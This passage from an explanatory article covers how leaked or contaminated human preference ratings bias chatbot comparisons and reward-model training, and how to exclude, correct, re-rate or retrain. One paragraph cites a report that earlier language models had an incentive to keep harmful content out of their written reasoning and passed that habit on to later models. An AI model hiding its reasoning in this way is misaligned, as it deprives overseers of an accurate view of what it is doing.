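The 18.6% figure needs some caution. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the majority verdicts of randomly drawn panels of five raters. Their appendix counts 17 prompts whose verdict flipped when the panels included only consistent raters, and 11 when they included only inconsistent ones. Seventeen out of 150 is 11.3%, and the published percentage roughly matches the two counts added together. Li and colleagues had also chosen their prompts to include many borderline cases, aiming for 64% near the middle of the harm scale, so an ordinary dataset would probably have fewer flips.

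The filter may also have removed the wrong people. Li and colleagues created the prompts by having an AI model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and then selecting 150. Prompts on the same theme can therefore differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful reader might give a harmless question about self-injury a score of 10 and a dangerous one 90, while someone who reacts only to the topic might give both 80. By the filter's measure, the careful reader is less consistent, and her average is also lower. Some people really were inconsistent, including one who gave two nearly identical requests for sabotaging a nuclear reactor scores of 100 and 0, but the filter did not use such pairs to decide whom to remove.

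For training data, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding ratings mainly when the problem is confined to identifiable raters or items, because exclusion can remove good ratings along with bad ones. They leave open whether exclusion improves a reward model.

Exposed raters are rarely a random sample either. People who worked on an earlier project have more experience than newcomers, and people who recognise a chatbot's style probably use chatbots a lot. The best way to estimate $e$ is to compare the same two groups on ratings that the exposure couldn't have affected. Suppose that in the week before the page went wrong, the exposed raters had chosen A 58% of the time and the others 54%. About 4 points of the 21-point gap would then come from differences between the raters and about 17 from the exposure, which would be a good case for discarding the affected ratings.

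If the company has no earlier ratings, it can calculate how different the exposed raters' preferences would have had to be to change the conclusion. Chatbot A loses its lead only if they would have chosen it in fewer than 70 of their 200 comparisons (35%) if they hadn't seen the names. Everyone else chose it in 53.75% of comparisons. A difference that large is possible but would need an explanation.

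### Exclusions that depend on the responses

Discarding ratings can also create a difference between two models where none existed. Political scientists have studied the same problem in experiments on public opinion. Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment alike on average, but they may stop being alike if researchers then drop people because of something the treatment could have influenced. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows that the resulting bias can go in either direction and be of any size.

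They demonstrated this in a 2017 experiment with about 1,200 people. Participants all read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court, and said how likely they were to vote to keep her in office. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible US Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for her by 0.214 points on a four-point scale.

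The researchers then split the participants by how close they felt to Eid politically. The Trump sentence appeared to raise support by 0.257 points among those who felt close to her and to lower it by 0.460 points among the rest. Both estimates were biased, even though they were highly significant.

The sentence made Eid seem more conservative, so the participants who felt close to her after reading it were themselves more conservative than those who felt close to her without having read it. The apparent rise in support came from comparing conservatives who had read about Trump with moderates who hadn't.

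This mistake is common even among specialists. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals and found that 35 had selected participants or adjusted results using something the treatment could have affected. About one in four had dropped participants or analysed only part of the sample on that basis.

In a comparison of AI models, the "treatment" is the model whose responses a rater sees. Suppose 100 raters mark answers from chatbot A as pass or fail, and another 100 do the same for chatbot B. Half of each group are experts, who would pass 70% of either chatbot's answers, and half are novices, who would pass 50%. Both chatbots should therefore score 60%. But B writes long, technical answers that are harder to read, and 30 of its novices secretly ask an AI model for help. If the company catches them and discards their ratings, 50 experts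 and 20 novices remain for B, and its score rises to about 64%. B then appears better than A because its harder answers led to the removal of novices, who pass fewer answers than experts do.

Excluding the same number of raters from each group wouldn't prove that the groups still match. The company might have excluded 30 novices from B's group and 30 experts from A's, perhaps because the experts recognised A's answers from an earlier project.

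In side-by-side comparisons, every rater sees both chatbots, so discarding a rating removes one judgement of each. This avoids the problem above, but discarding can still change the mix of questions. Suppose A wins half of 700 comparisons on easy questions and 70% of 300 on hard ones, for an overall win rate of 56%. Suppose also that raters asked a chatbot about 200 of the hard questions, but that this changed none of their verdicts. If the company discards those 200 ratings, A's win rate falls to 52.5%, because most of the hard questions, where A does best, are gone. Collecting new ratings for those questions would restore the original mix.

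Discarding ratings because the rater correctly guessed which model wrote a response is the riskiest exclusion. Montgomery and colleagues say researchers shouldn't drop people for guessing a study's purpose, and dropping ratings because the rater guessed the model creates the same problem. In the earlier blinding example, raters credited chatbot A with whichever response they preferred, so discarding every rating with a correct guess would leave only the 30 of 100 ratings that favored B.

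Exclusions are much safer when they depend only on what happened before the rater saw any response. They can be based on a match between the logs of two projects, for example, or on an attention check given before the company assigns raters to models. The rater in the medical example would have seen the answer sheet whichever chatbots the company tested, so discarding her ratings on the questions she remembered doesn't favour either chatbot as the exclusions in the examples above do.

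### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

Clinical researchers have two standard ways of handling patients who don't follow the trial protocol. In an *intention-to-treat analysis*, they count every patient in the group she was randomly assigned to, even if she never took the drug. This keeps the groups comparable. In a *per-protocol analysis*, they count only the patients who followed the protocol. This can show more directly what the drug does when people take it, but it may be misleading if the patients who stop taking it are sicker than the rest.

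Keeping every rating on the intention-to-treat principle would usually be a mistake. In the example with 100 raters per chatbot, suppose the 30 novices who asked an AI model for help copied its verdicts, and the model passed 90% of B's answers. B scores 72% with every rater included and about 64% without those 30. The correct score is 60%, so discarding their ratings reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

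The principle works in medicine because a patient's recovery is a real result whether or not she took her pills. A copied verdict doesn't measure B's answers, because the rater never formed an opinion of them. Keeping everyone preserves the balance between the groups but leaves the false measurements in place. Clinical researchers face the same problem when an assessor learns which patients received the drug, and counting every patient doesn't solve it either.

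Intention-to-treat analysis is right when a company is testing its rating process. Suppose it randomly gives half its raters new instructions that forbid AI help, to see whether their ratings become more accurate. It should count everyone who received the instructions, including those who ignored them, because the instructions are less effective if many raters ignore them. If it counted only the raters who complied, it would be comparing them with a group that still included people who would have ignored the instructions.

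Montgomery and colleagues make a similar distinction. They recommend intention-to-treat as a simple, unbiased estimate of the effect of assigning people to a treatment, but point out that the researcher may not have wanted to know that effect. A developer comparing two chatbots usually wants to know how good the responses seem to people who judge them as the protocol intended. In principle, the per-protocol result is closer to that, provided the exclusions don't depend on the responses.

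### Everything from the rater, or only what came after

If the log shows that a rater first opened an answer sheet on 10 March, the sheet can't have influenced the ratings she submitted before then, so it isn't a reason to discard them. Her later ratings on questions that don't appear on the sheet are probably sound too. Discarding all her ratings would waste good data and, if she has unusual expertise, remove a point of view that the other raters may not share.

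The date of exposure only helps if earlier ratings stay fixed. Some platforms let raters reopen items and change their answers, so the company should use the version she submitted before the exposure. If everyone rates the easy questions first, keeping only her early ratings will give those questions more weight. Presenting the questions in random order avoids this.

If a platform fault exposes every rater at once, for example by showing the models' names on every page, the company can discard all of the project's ratings from when the fault began until it was repaired. This doesn't single out any particular kind of rater, so it avoids most of the problems with selective exclusion.

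Secret AI use is harder to date, because a company rarely catches a rater on the day she starts. If it keeps all her ratings from before the day of discovery, it is assuming, with little evidence, that it caught her immediately. It could instead look for the last time she worked under supervision and treat all her ratings since then as doubtful.

The formula for discarding can account for this doubt. If there is a probability $p$ that the earlier ratings are contaminated, the expected squared bias is $p$ times as large, which is equivalent to multiplying $d$ by $\sqrt{p}$. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rater was already copying a chatbot, and that copying shifts her ratings by 20 points. This is equivalent to a known shift of 6.3 points. If her earlier ratings make up 200 of a project's 1,000, the threshold is 4 points, so the company should discard them even though they are probably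 fine. If they make up only 20, the threshold is about 11 points, so the company should keep them.

There is a good case for discarding every rating from a prolific rater who hid what she was doing. The case is weak for a rater who reported an exposure and can say when it happened, because that information lets the company keep most of her work.

### Rules written in advance

In the 1,000-comparison example, a reasonable person could defend either 58% or 53.75%. If the company chooses after seeing both numbers, outsiders can't know whether it would have made the same choice if the exposed raters had favoured B. They have much better grounds for trusting the result if the company wrote down a rule before collecting any ratings.

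Such a rule should specify what evidence leads to which exclusion. For example, a company might discard the ratings a rater submitted after the models' names appeared on her screen, according to the log, and all her ratings on questions for which she had seen the expected answer. It might keep ratings from people who are suspected only because they worked fast, until a second check confirms the suspicion. The rule should also specify which result the company will treat as the main one.

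No rule can cover every accident, so the company can leave unforeseen cases to someone who sees the item, the time and the evidence of exposure, but not which response the rater chose. That person can't favour either chatbot, even unconsciously, and can usually still judge how serious the exposure was.

Velutharambath and colleagues removed people from their own survey who finished in under two minutes, and one who hadn't given consent. Nine of the remaining 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which the instructions hadn't forbidden. The researchers kept these nine in the overall sample but excluded them from the analysis of written opinions on how AI-generated text affects research. That seems reasonable, because people who used a chatbot can still have ticked boxes accurately, but the chatbot may have generated the opinions they submitted.

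For studies that restrict AI use, they advise researchers to disclose their exclusion criteria and compare the results before and after filtering. An AI developer can report that A won 58.0% of all 1,000 comparisons and 53.75% of the 800 by raters who hadn't seen the names. It should also say how many ratings it excluded and why, and break down the exclusions by model if each rater saw only one model.

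Publishing both results matters most when they lead to different conclusions. Suppose A had again won 580 of the 1,000 comparisons, but the exposed raters had chosen it 180 times out of 200. The other raters would then have chosen A in exactly half of their 800 comparisons. Anyone who saw only the overall result would think A was clearly better, even though its whole lead came from raters who knew which chatbot they were voting for.

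## Can contaminated ratings be corrected instead?

A company that reports both 58.0% and 53.75% still doesn't know what chatbot A's win rate would have been without the leak, but it can try to estimate it. Every estimation method needs some information about the contamination, such as how often it changed a rating or which ratings it could have affected. The less the company knows, the wider the range of win rates it has to accept.

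### Random flips at a known rate

The easiest fault to correct is one that reverses ratings at random. Suppose a bug swapped the two responses' labels in a random tenth of 1,000 comparisons, so that votes for A went into the file as votes for B and the other way round. If $\theta$ is A's true win rate and $e$ is the share of flipped ratings, then

$$\text{observed} = \theta(1-e) + (1-\theta)e$$

The first term is A's real wins that the file records correctly, and the second is B's wins that it credits to A. Solving for $\theta$ gives

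$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} - e}{1-2e}$$

With 58% observed and $e = 0.1$, the true win rate is 0.48/0.8, or 60%.

The correction widens A's lead but doesn't change the winner, so it is useful mainly when the size of the lead matters, for instance when the company will release A only if it wins at least 60% of comparisons.

Dividing by 0.8 also increases the standard error, from about 1.6 points to 2.0. The correction becomes very unreliable at higher flip rates. If $e$ were 0.4, an observed 58% would be corrected to 90%, with a standard error of almost 8 points. If the company had estimated $e$ at 0.4 but the true value was 0.42, the corrected figure should have been 100%.

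Most real contamination pushes ratings in one direction instead.

### Errors that favour one side

The formula can be extended to errors that are more common in one direction. Let $a$ be the probability that a rater who really prefers A votes for A, and $b$ the probability that a rater who really prefers B votes for A anyway. Then

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} - b}{a - b}$$

This is the same calculation that recovered the share of contaminated raters from an imperfect check. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to correct scores from automated graders. In one of their illustrations, a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is higher.

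Unlike the correction for random flips, this one can erase a lead. If $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.20, A's 58% becomes 50.7%.

The company would have to measure $a$ and $b$, for example by asking unexposed raters to judge some of the same items. Suppose these raters prefer A on 100 items and B on another 100. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a margin of error of about 7 points on the 50.7%. Collecting more contaminated ratings, however many, would only reduce this to about 6 points, because the remaining error comes from uncertainty about $a$ and $b$.

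The method fails completely if contaminated votes carry no information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the grader to do better than random guessing, which here means that $a$ must exceed $b$. The estimate becomes noisy well before the two are equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the variance grows with $1/(a-b)^2$, so halving the gap quadruples the variance. Epidemiologists, who use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, have long warned against applying it indiscriminately.

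### Correcting the training loss

A similar correction works on training data, even though nobody knows which preference pairs are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan developed it in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss as an ordinary reward model, but it scores a response by how much more likely the language model has become to write it since this stage of training began.

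If the file says that a rater preferred B, there is a probability $e$ that she really preferred A. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO takes the loss for the recorded choice, subtracts some of the loss for the opposite choice, and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recorded}} - e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}$$

In the earlier example, where A scores one point more than B, the ordinary loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. With $e = 0.1$, the robust losses are 0.19 and 1.44. When a rater really prefers A, the file records A nine times out of ten, so the robust loss averages 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1.44, or 0.31, which is the same as the ordinary loss with a clean file.

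Robust DPO's correction is right on average, but it makes individual pairs more influential. It adds $e/(1-2e)$ to how strongly each pair pushes on the gap, so a wrongly recorded pair also pushes harder in the wrong direction. The correction relies on correct pairs outnumbering wrong ones. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that it needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as much data as training on clean pairs, or about 1.6 times as much when 10% of pairs are flipped and 25 times as much when 40% are.

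They tested it by training a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences for 10,000 training pairs, and the researchers flipped 40% of them at random. After 1,000 training steps, the robust model's reviews averaged 0.99 on the classifier, as high as with clean data, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO. An existing method, which adds some of the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, scored 0.83.

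The correction also helped in the conventional pipeline with a separate reward model, where it raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94, still short of the 0.99 achieved with clean data.

The researchers knew the flip rate in this test because they had flipped the labels themselves. In a second test, on Anthropic's public dialogue data, the true rate was unknown, so they tried four values and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. With GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate over the starting model by 51%, and ordinary DPO improved it by 46%.

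Choosing the rate this way is risky after a leak. If the held-out pairs come from the same exposed raters, the rate that best reproduces their bias will score highest. A company would need held-out pairs from raters who were not exposed.

### Flips that depend on the item

Even honest mistakes aren't equally likely on every item. A rater is more likely to choose the wrong response when both are long and technical than when one is obviously nonsense. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., AAAI 2026) therefore estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, using a method called Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO).

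A small logistic model predicts the flip probability $\varepsilon$ from the length of the responses, how predictable the language model finds their text, and how strongly it favours one over the other. If $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded choice, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)\big]$$

Suppose the language model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, but the recorded label is B. Ordinary DPO pushes the model towards B with a weight of 0.73. If the estimated probability that the label was flipped is 10%, FA-DPO reduces that weight to 0.50. At 50%, the pair has no effect on training. At 80%, the label is probably wrong, so FA-DPO pushes the model towards A with a weight of 0.18.

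The two models depend on each other, so training alternates between them. The flip model gets a head start, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped in one dataset, this warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

For the main experiments, Xu, Ye and colleagues flipped labels in two preference datasets according to a rule based on features of the responses. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model and measured how often it ranked the better response higher on pairs with no added flips. These are the results for UltraFeedback, the harder of the two datasets:

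| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO helped at low flip rates, but at 40% it did worse than no correction, possibly because it assumes every pair is equally likely to be flipped. That wasn't true here, so its larger training updates may have done more harm than good. FA-DPO also did best with two larger models. With 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 78.9% accuracy with FA-DPO and 65.0% with ordinary DPO.

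Comparisons of the models' own responses give less consistent results. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, another AI model preferred the FA-DPO model's responses to the starting model's 69.8% of the time, against 64.4% for ordinary DPO, a much smaller gap than the 19 points in accuracy. Ordinary DPO's win rate also rose from 56.4% to 64.7% as flips increased from 20% to 30%, so some of the variation is presumably chance. On the other dataset, the win rates at 40% flips were 78.6% for FA-DPO and 26.9% for ordinary DPO.

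All the added flips were simulated, in a way that suited FA-DPO. FA-DPO predicted the flip probability from response length, and the simulated probability had a correlation of 0.95 with the average length of the responses. A leak follows other patterns, such as which questions were on the answer sheet and who had read it.

FA-DPO also assumes that, for any given pair, a vote for A is as likely to be wrong as a vote for B, because its features are the same whichever response the file lists as the winner. But a rater who votes for A because she recognises it errs only towards A. The proof that the flip model converges also assumes that the language model already predicts true preferences accurately. If votes from enough exposed raters have shifted the language model's predictions towards A, FA-DPO could treat honest votes for B as the flipped ones.

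A company could adapt the idea by using its logs to predict flips, for example from whether the models' names were on screen, and by allowing a different flip probability in each direction. That seems more promising for leaks than using response length, but Xu, Ye and colleagues didn't test it.

### Knowing only how many ratings are contaminated

If a company knows roughly how many ratings are contaminated but not which ones, or how much they changed, it can work out only a range for the true win rate. Suppose chatbot A won 580 of 1,000 comparisons with chatbot B, and 200 of the ratings are contaminated. If all 200 were votes for A, then A won 380 of the 800 clean ratings, or 47.5%. If all 200 were votes for B, then A won 580 of the 800, or 72.5%. A's true win rate could be anywhere between those figures, so the company can't say which chatbot won.

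This range depends on the assumption that the contaminated raters would otherwise have voted like everyone else. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a distinction that the economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski drew in 1995: data are "contaminated" if the errors are unrelated to the true values and "corrupted" if they may be related. Secret chatbot use probably produces corrupted data, because raters ask for help with the items they find hardest.

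Without that assumption, the 200 raters' real preferences could have been anything. A's true win rate could be anywhere from 38%, if all 200 voted for A but preferred B, to 78%, if all 200 voted for B but preferred A.

More ratings from the same process would not narrow either range, but knowing more about the contamination would. If the company is sure that the leak could only have helped A, the true rate can't be above 58%, and the first range shrinks to 47.5–58%, which still leaves the winner unclear.

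Assuming a limit on the size of the effect helps more. Suppose the company takes the 7.5-point shift from author labels and doubles it to be cautious. A 15-point shift in a fifth of the ratings moves the total by 3 points, which puts A's true rate between 55% and 61%. This range is reliable only if the shift is no larger than 15 points.

The company can also ask how much contamination it would take to overturn the result. Leaving chance error aside, A stays ahead in the worst case if less than 16% of the ratings are contaminated, or less than 8% if the errors may be related to raters' real preferences. The company doesn't need to know the exact share, because an upper limit is enough to calculate the bounds (*Lee Bounds for Random Objects*, 2026).

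When each rater sees only one chatbot, the uncertainty from the two sets of ratings adds up. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives the bounds for a trial of two treatments in which some results are unusable. Suppose 10% of the ratings for each chatbot are unusable, and 64% of the usable ratings for A and 60% of those for B are passes. The true difference could be anything from 6.4 points in B's favour to 13.6 points in A's. That range is 20 points wide, which is the sum of the two unusable shares.

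### Re-rating a sample

In that last case the company knows which ratings are unusable, so it can ask new raters to judge a random sample of the affected items instead of assuming the worst about those ratings.

In the 1,000-comparison example, the 800 ratings from unexposed raters put A at 53.75%. Suppose fresh raters redo 50 of the 200 affected items, and A wins 27 of them, or 54%. The company weights each figure by the share of items it represents:

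$$0.8 \times 53.75\% + 0.2 \times 54\% = 53.8\%$$

The combined estimate has a standard error of about 2.0 points, compared with 1.8 if the company had discarded the 200 ratings. It is less precise because only 50 new ratings represent a fifth of the items.

In return, the result no longer depends on the affected items resembling the rest. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, discarding 200 ratings of hard questions lowered A's win rate from 56% to 52.5%. If fresh raters redid 50 of those questions and A won its usual 70%, weighting those 50 ratings to represent all 200 would bring the average back to 56%.

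With 50 new ratings, the protection is worth the loss of precision if A's true win rate on the affected items differs from its rate on the others by more than about 5 points. Redoing about 90 of the 200 items avoids that loss, making the estimate as precise as discarding does, and redoing all 200 reduces the standard error to 1.6 points. When the company knows which ratings are affected, re-rating is usually the best repair because it requires no assumptions about how the exposure changed them.

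The sample has to be random. If the manager picks the items that are quickest to judge, the new ratings are weak evidence about the rest. The fresh raters should also resemble the people they replace, so if mainly experts saw the faulty page, other experts should redo the items.

The old ratings may still be useful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small set of human ratings to correct a large set from an automated grader. Here the exposed raters' ratings would take the place of the grader's, and the fresh raters' ratings would be used to correct them. Suppose the exposed raters had chosen A on 38 of the 50 items that fresh raters redid. The fresh raters chose it on 27, which is 22 points lower. The exposed raters chose A on 112 of the other 150 affected items, or 74.7%. Subtracting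 22 points gives an estimate of 52.7% for the affected items.

This estimate is unbiased no matter how the exposure affected the ratings, but it may not be more precise than the plain 54%. If the old and new ratings differ on only 11 items, all in the same direction, the standard error for the affected items falls from 7.0 points to 6.9. If they differ on 21 items, 16 in one direction and 5 in the other, the standard error rises to 9.3. The second case seems more likely, since even blinded experts in GDPval agreed only 71% of the time. A refined version in the same paper avoids most of this loss of precision by giving the old ratings less weight when they predict the new ones poorly.

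Chen and colleagues prove that their approach has lower variance in large samples than the formula with $a$ and $b$. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because it still works when the re-rated items differ in kind from the rest, as long as the error rates are the same for both. That advantage matters if a company has to reuse an older set of double-rated items, but not if it can draw a random sample of the affected items.

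### Estimating each rater's reliability

All these methods need information from outside the ratings. A much older approach tries to do without it. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often different observers made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the patients' true answers. Applied to raters, their method works roughly as follows:

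1. Take the majority answer to each item as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each rater's answers with it to estimate how often she is wrong.
3. Work out the probable answer to each item again, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The reliable rater says A and the others say B. Her vote multiplies the odds of A by 9, while each of theirs multiplies the odds of B by 1.5. The overall odds of A are 9 to 2.25, so the method gives A an 80% probability of being right, even though most raters said B.

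This works well for reducing the influence of a rater who clicks at random, but less well for matters of taste, because it treats an unusual preference as an error. It can fail badly after a leak, which can violate an assumption that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states for the model, that raters' mistakes on an item are independent of one another once the true answer is known.

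Suppose five raters judge whether answers to medical questions are correct, and three of them follow the same old answer sheet, which is wrong on 20% of questions. The other two work honestly and are right 90% of the time. The three always agree, so the provisional truth always matches the sheet. The method then estimates that the exposed raters are right 100% of the time and the honest ones only 74%. Further rounds don't help, because the honest raters now have even less influence.

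Research on automated graders shows how much shared mistakes can reduce the value of extra votes. If $n$ votes each have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, their average is about as precise as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.66–0.71 between the errors of repeated verdicts from one family of models on a test set, and 0.94–0.97 for another. At 0.7, nine votes are worth about 1.4. Mixing different families of models did not restore independence either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of models did worse than its best member, because weaker models that shared the same errors outvoted it.

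Human raters who work alone are presumably less alike than copies of a model, but raters who share an answer sheet may be more alike. Newer methods try to account for this similarity. *CARE* (2026), for example, models hidden influences that affect all the graders at once, such as a preference for longer answers. But it is hard to tell from the ratings alone whether raters agree because of a shared leak or because they share good judgement. Peer prediction can distinguish the two only if the company has a good copy of whatever the raters were using.

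If the company knows who saw the sheet, a simple fix is to count all the exposed raters as one. In the five-rater example, that leaves one vote for the sheet and two honest votes. If the honest raters make their mistakes independently, the majority is now right on about 95% of questions, up from 80%. The model also assumes that a rater's reliability never changes, so someone exposed halfway through should count as two raters, one before the exposure and one after.

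## When must a reward model or a training run be redone?

Correcting ratings does not change a model already trained on them. A company that discovers contamination after training has to decide how much of the training to repeat, based on how far the bad ratings have spread.

### How a bad rating spreads

Suppose the faulty page from the earlier example, which showed some raters the name of the chatbot that wrote each response, was collecting preference pairs for training. The raters who saw the names leaned towards chatbot A. The file doesn't include the names, so the reward model learns to favour whatever distinguishes A's text, such as its length or its em dashes.

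The bias may be small at this stage. If a fifth of the ratings shifted by 7.5 percentage points, as choices did when readers saw true author labels, the overall shift is 1.5 points. Two responses that blinded raters would choose equally often now come out at 51.5% to 48.5%, and the reward model gives A's style a bonus of about 0.06.

Training a language model against that reward model can make the bias much larger. Developers usually reward the language model for high scores but penalise it for drifting too far from where it started. In theory, the best it can do is to reweight its original probabilities according to the scores:

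$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of response $y$, $r(y)$ is its score, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally used A's style in half its answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus multiplies the odds of that style by 1.8, so it appears in 65% of answers. With $\beta = 0.02$, it appears in 95%. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, but a 1.5-point bias in the ratings can still cause a much larger change in behaviour. Random errors are less dangerous because they don't favour any particular style.

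The bias can also reach data that no exposed rater worked on. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes 81,973 preference pairs that the company Skywork assembled from public sources. People labelled 17% of them. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, chose the winner in 73%, and GPT-4 chose it in the rest. The researchers also used an early version of their own reward model to select safety examples, and kept only the pairs it already ranked correctly. If contaminated ratings had biased ArmoRM, most of the new dataset could share the bias, and deleting the original ratings would not remove it.

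Language models can also pass habits on to later models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. That incentive may therefore have kept affecting models after the training that created it had ended.

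Each rating slightly changes a huge number of the model's parameters, and every later adjustment starts from the result. The trained model therefore has no separate record of the rating that someone could find and remove. The only sure way to find out what the model would have been like without the rating is to retrain from a point before it had any effect.

### Four possible responses

Suppose the last stage of training a company's language model is scheduled to take ten days. For the first five days, the company uses a reward model trained on 48,000 clean preference pairs. On day five, it switches to a new reward model also trained on another 2,000 pairs. On day eight, it discovers that the raters behind those 2,000 pairs had seen the chatbots' names. It has a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the language model, from just before the switch.

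| Response | What the company does | Training lost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and disclose | Finishes the run and reports the problem | None | Everything the model learned from the bad ratings |
| Retrain the reward model | Finishes the run with a clean reward model | None | Habits from days five to eight |
| Return to a checkpoint | Repeats everything after day five | 3 days | Any bias from before day five |
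| Restart | Begins the run again | 8 days | Any bias in the starting model |

Continuing without retraining is the cheapest choice for the company, but any resulting flaws will affect the model's users and any developer who later trains on its outputs. Disclosing the contamination at least warns them. Disclosure is a reasonable response when tests show that the contamination made little difference, but much less so when the company hasn't tested its effect.

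Retraining the reward model needn't be expensive. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one from an 8-billion-parameter language model on 15,000 pairs, using a single graphics card. A large laboratory's reward model may cost far more to train, but should still cost much less than repeating a long reinforcement learning run.

A clean reward model won't necessarily remove a habit the language model has already learned. It stops rewarding A's style, but it won't penalize that style either if blinded raters don't mind it. If the developer measures drift from the original model, the drift penalty should gradually pull the language model back toward it, but two more days of training may not be enough.

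Returning to an earlier checkpoint is often the best compromise. The company also needs the old reward model and a record of which data each model was trained on. Without that record, it may not know whether contaminated data affected the checkpoint.

The company can usually restart from the pretrained model, because preference ratings are normally used only after *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In this example, the company still loses eight days of computing, and a new run can introduce new mistakes.

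### Which checks to make first

The company should begin with checks that need only its records, and leave those that need more computing until later:

1. Work out the share of the data affected, by topic as well as overall. The 2,000 suspect pairs are only 4% of the total. If they are all about medicine, and the file has only 4,000 medical pairs, half of what the reward model learned about medical answers came from exposed raters.
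2. Find the direction of the error, since one-sided mistakes are more dangerous than random ones.
3. Find out when the ratings entered the run. If no model has trained on them yet, there is nothing to redo. If they entered near the end, there is less to repeat, but their effect may still be large because little later training has diluted it.
4. Look for a clean checkpoint. The copy from day five isn't clean if the same raters had also chosen the example answers that the model learned from before the run began.
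5. Retrain the reward model without the suspect pairs, and see whether it ranks the language model's outputs differently.

For the last check, the company could score the same 1,000 pairs of responses with both the old and new reward models. The pairs should include responses the language model wrote late in the run, because training pushes it towards whatever the old reward model overrates.

Suppose the two reward models disagree about which response is better in 90 of the 1,000 pairs. Any change to the training data will alter some rankings, so this disagreement doesn't yet show that the suspect ratings mattered. For comparison, the company could train another reward model after removing 2,000 clean pairs at random. If that model disagrees with the old one on 80 pairs, the suspect ratings don't look unusually influential.

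But the total can hide a bias. If the old reward model prefers the response in A's style in 70 of the 90 disagreements, it has probably learned something from the leak, because an unbiased model should prefer A's style in about 45 if the styles are otherwise evenly matched.

If the rankings barely differ and show no such pattern, the company can finish the run and disclose the problem. If they clearly differ, it should return to the checkpoint from day five, because removing a known bias is worth losing three days. It should restart only if it has no clean checkpoint, and even then, switching to a clean reward model may be enough if most of the run is still ahead.

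A company that uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to replace, but it can train two as a test, one with the suspect preference pairs and one without. If the two models rank outputs differently, the company has to repeat the DPO stage, starting from the model it had before DPO.

### Tracing a bias to single ratings

Sometimes a company notices that its reward model has a strange preference but doesn't know which ratings caused it. It could remove each rating in turn and retrain, but 50,000 ratings would mean 50,000 training runs. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. Min and colleagues calculate the influence of preference pair $i$ as

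$$\text{influence}_i = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

The last term, $\nabla \ell_i$, describes how the pair's loss changes as the reward model's parameters change. $H$ measures how strongly the whole dataset constrains those parameters. The first term describes how the same parameter changes affect the loss on a separate set of trusted ratings. A positive result means giving this pair more weight would make the reward model do worse on the trusted set, so the pair is suspect.

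A simple example is a reward model that learns only one value, the gap between the scores of responses A and B. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is 0.995. The formula predicts that removing one vote for A would reduce the gap by 0.0137, and refitting the model gives 0.0138. But for 20 votes, adding up the individual estimates gives a reduction of 0.27, while refitting gives 0.32. Influence functions are therefore good for finding suspicious ratings, but a company that finds a large group of them should retrain to measure their combined effect.

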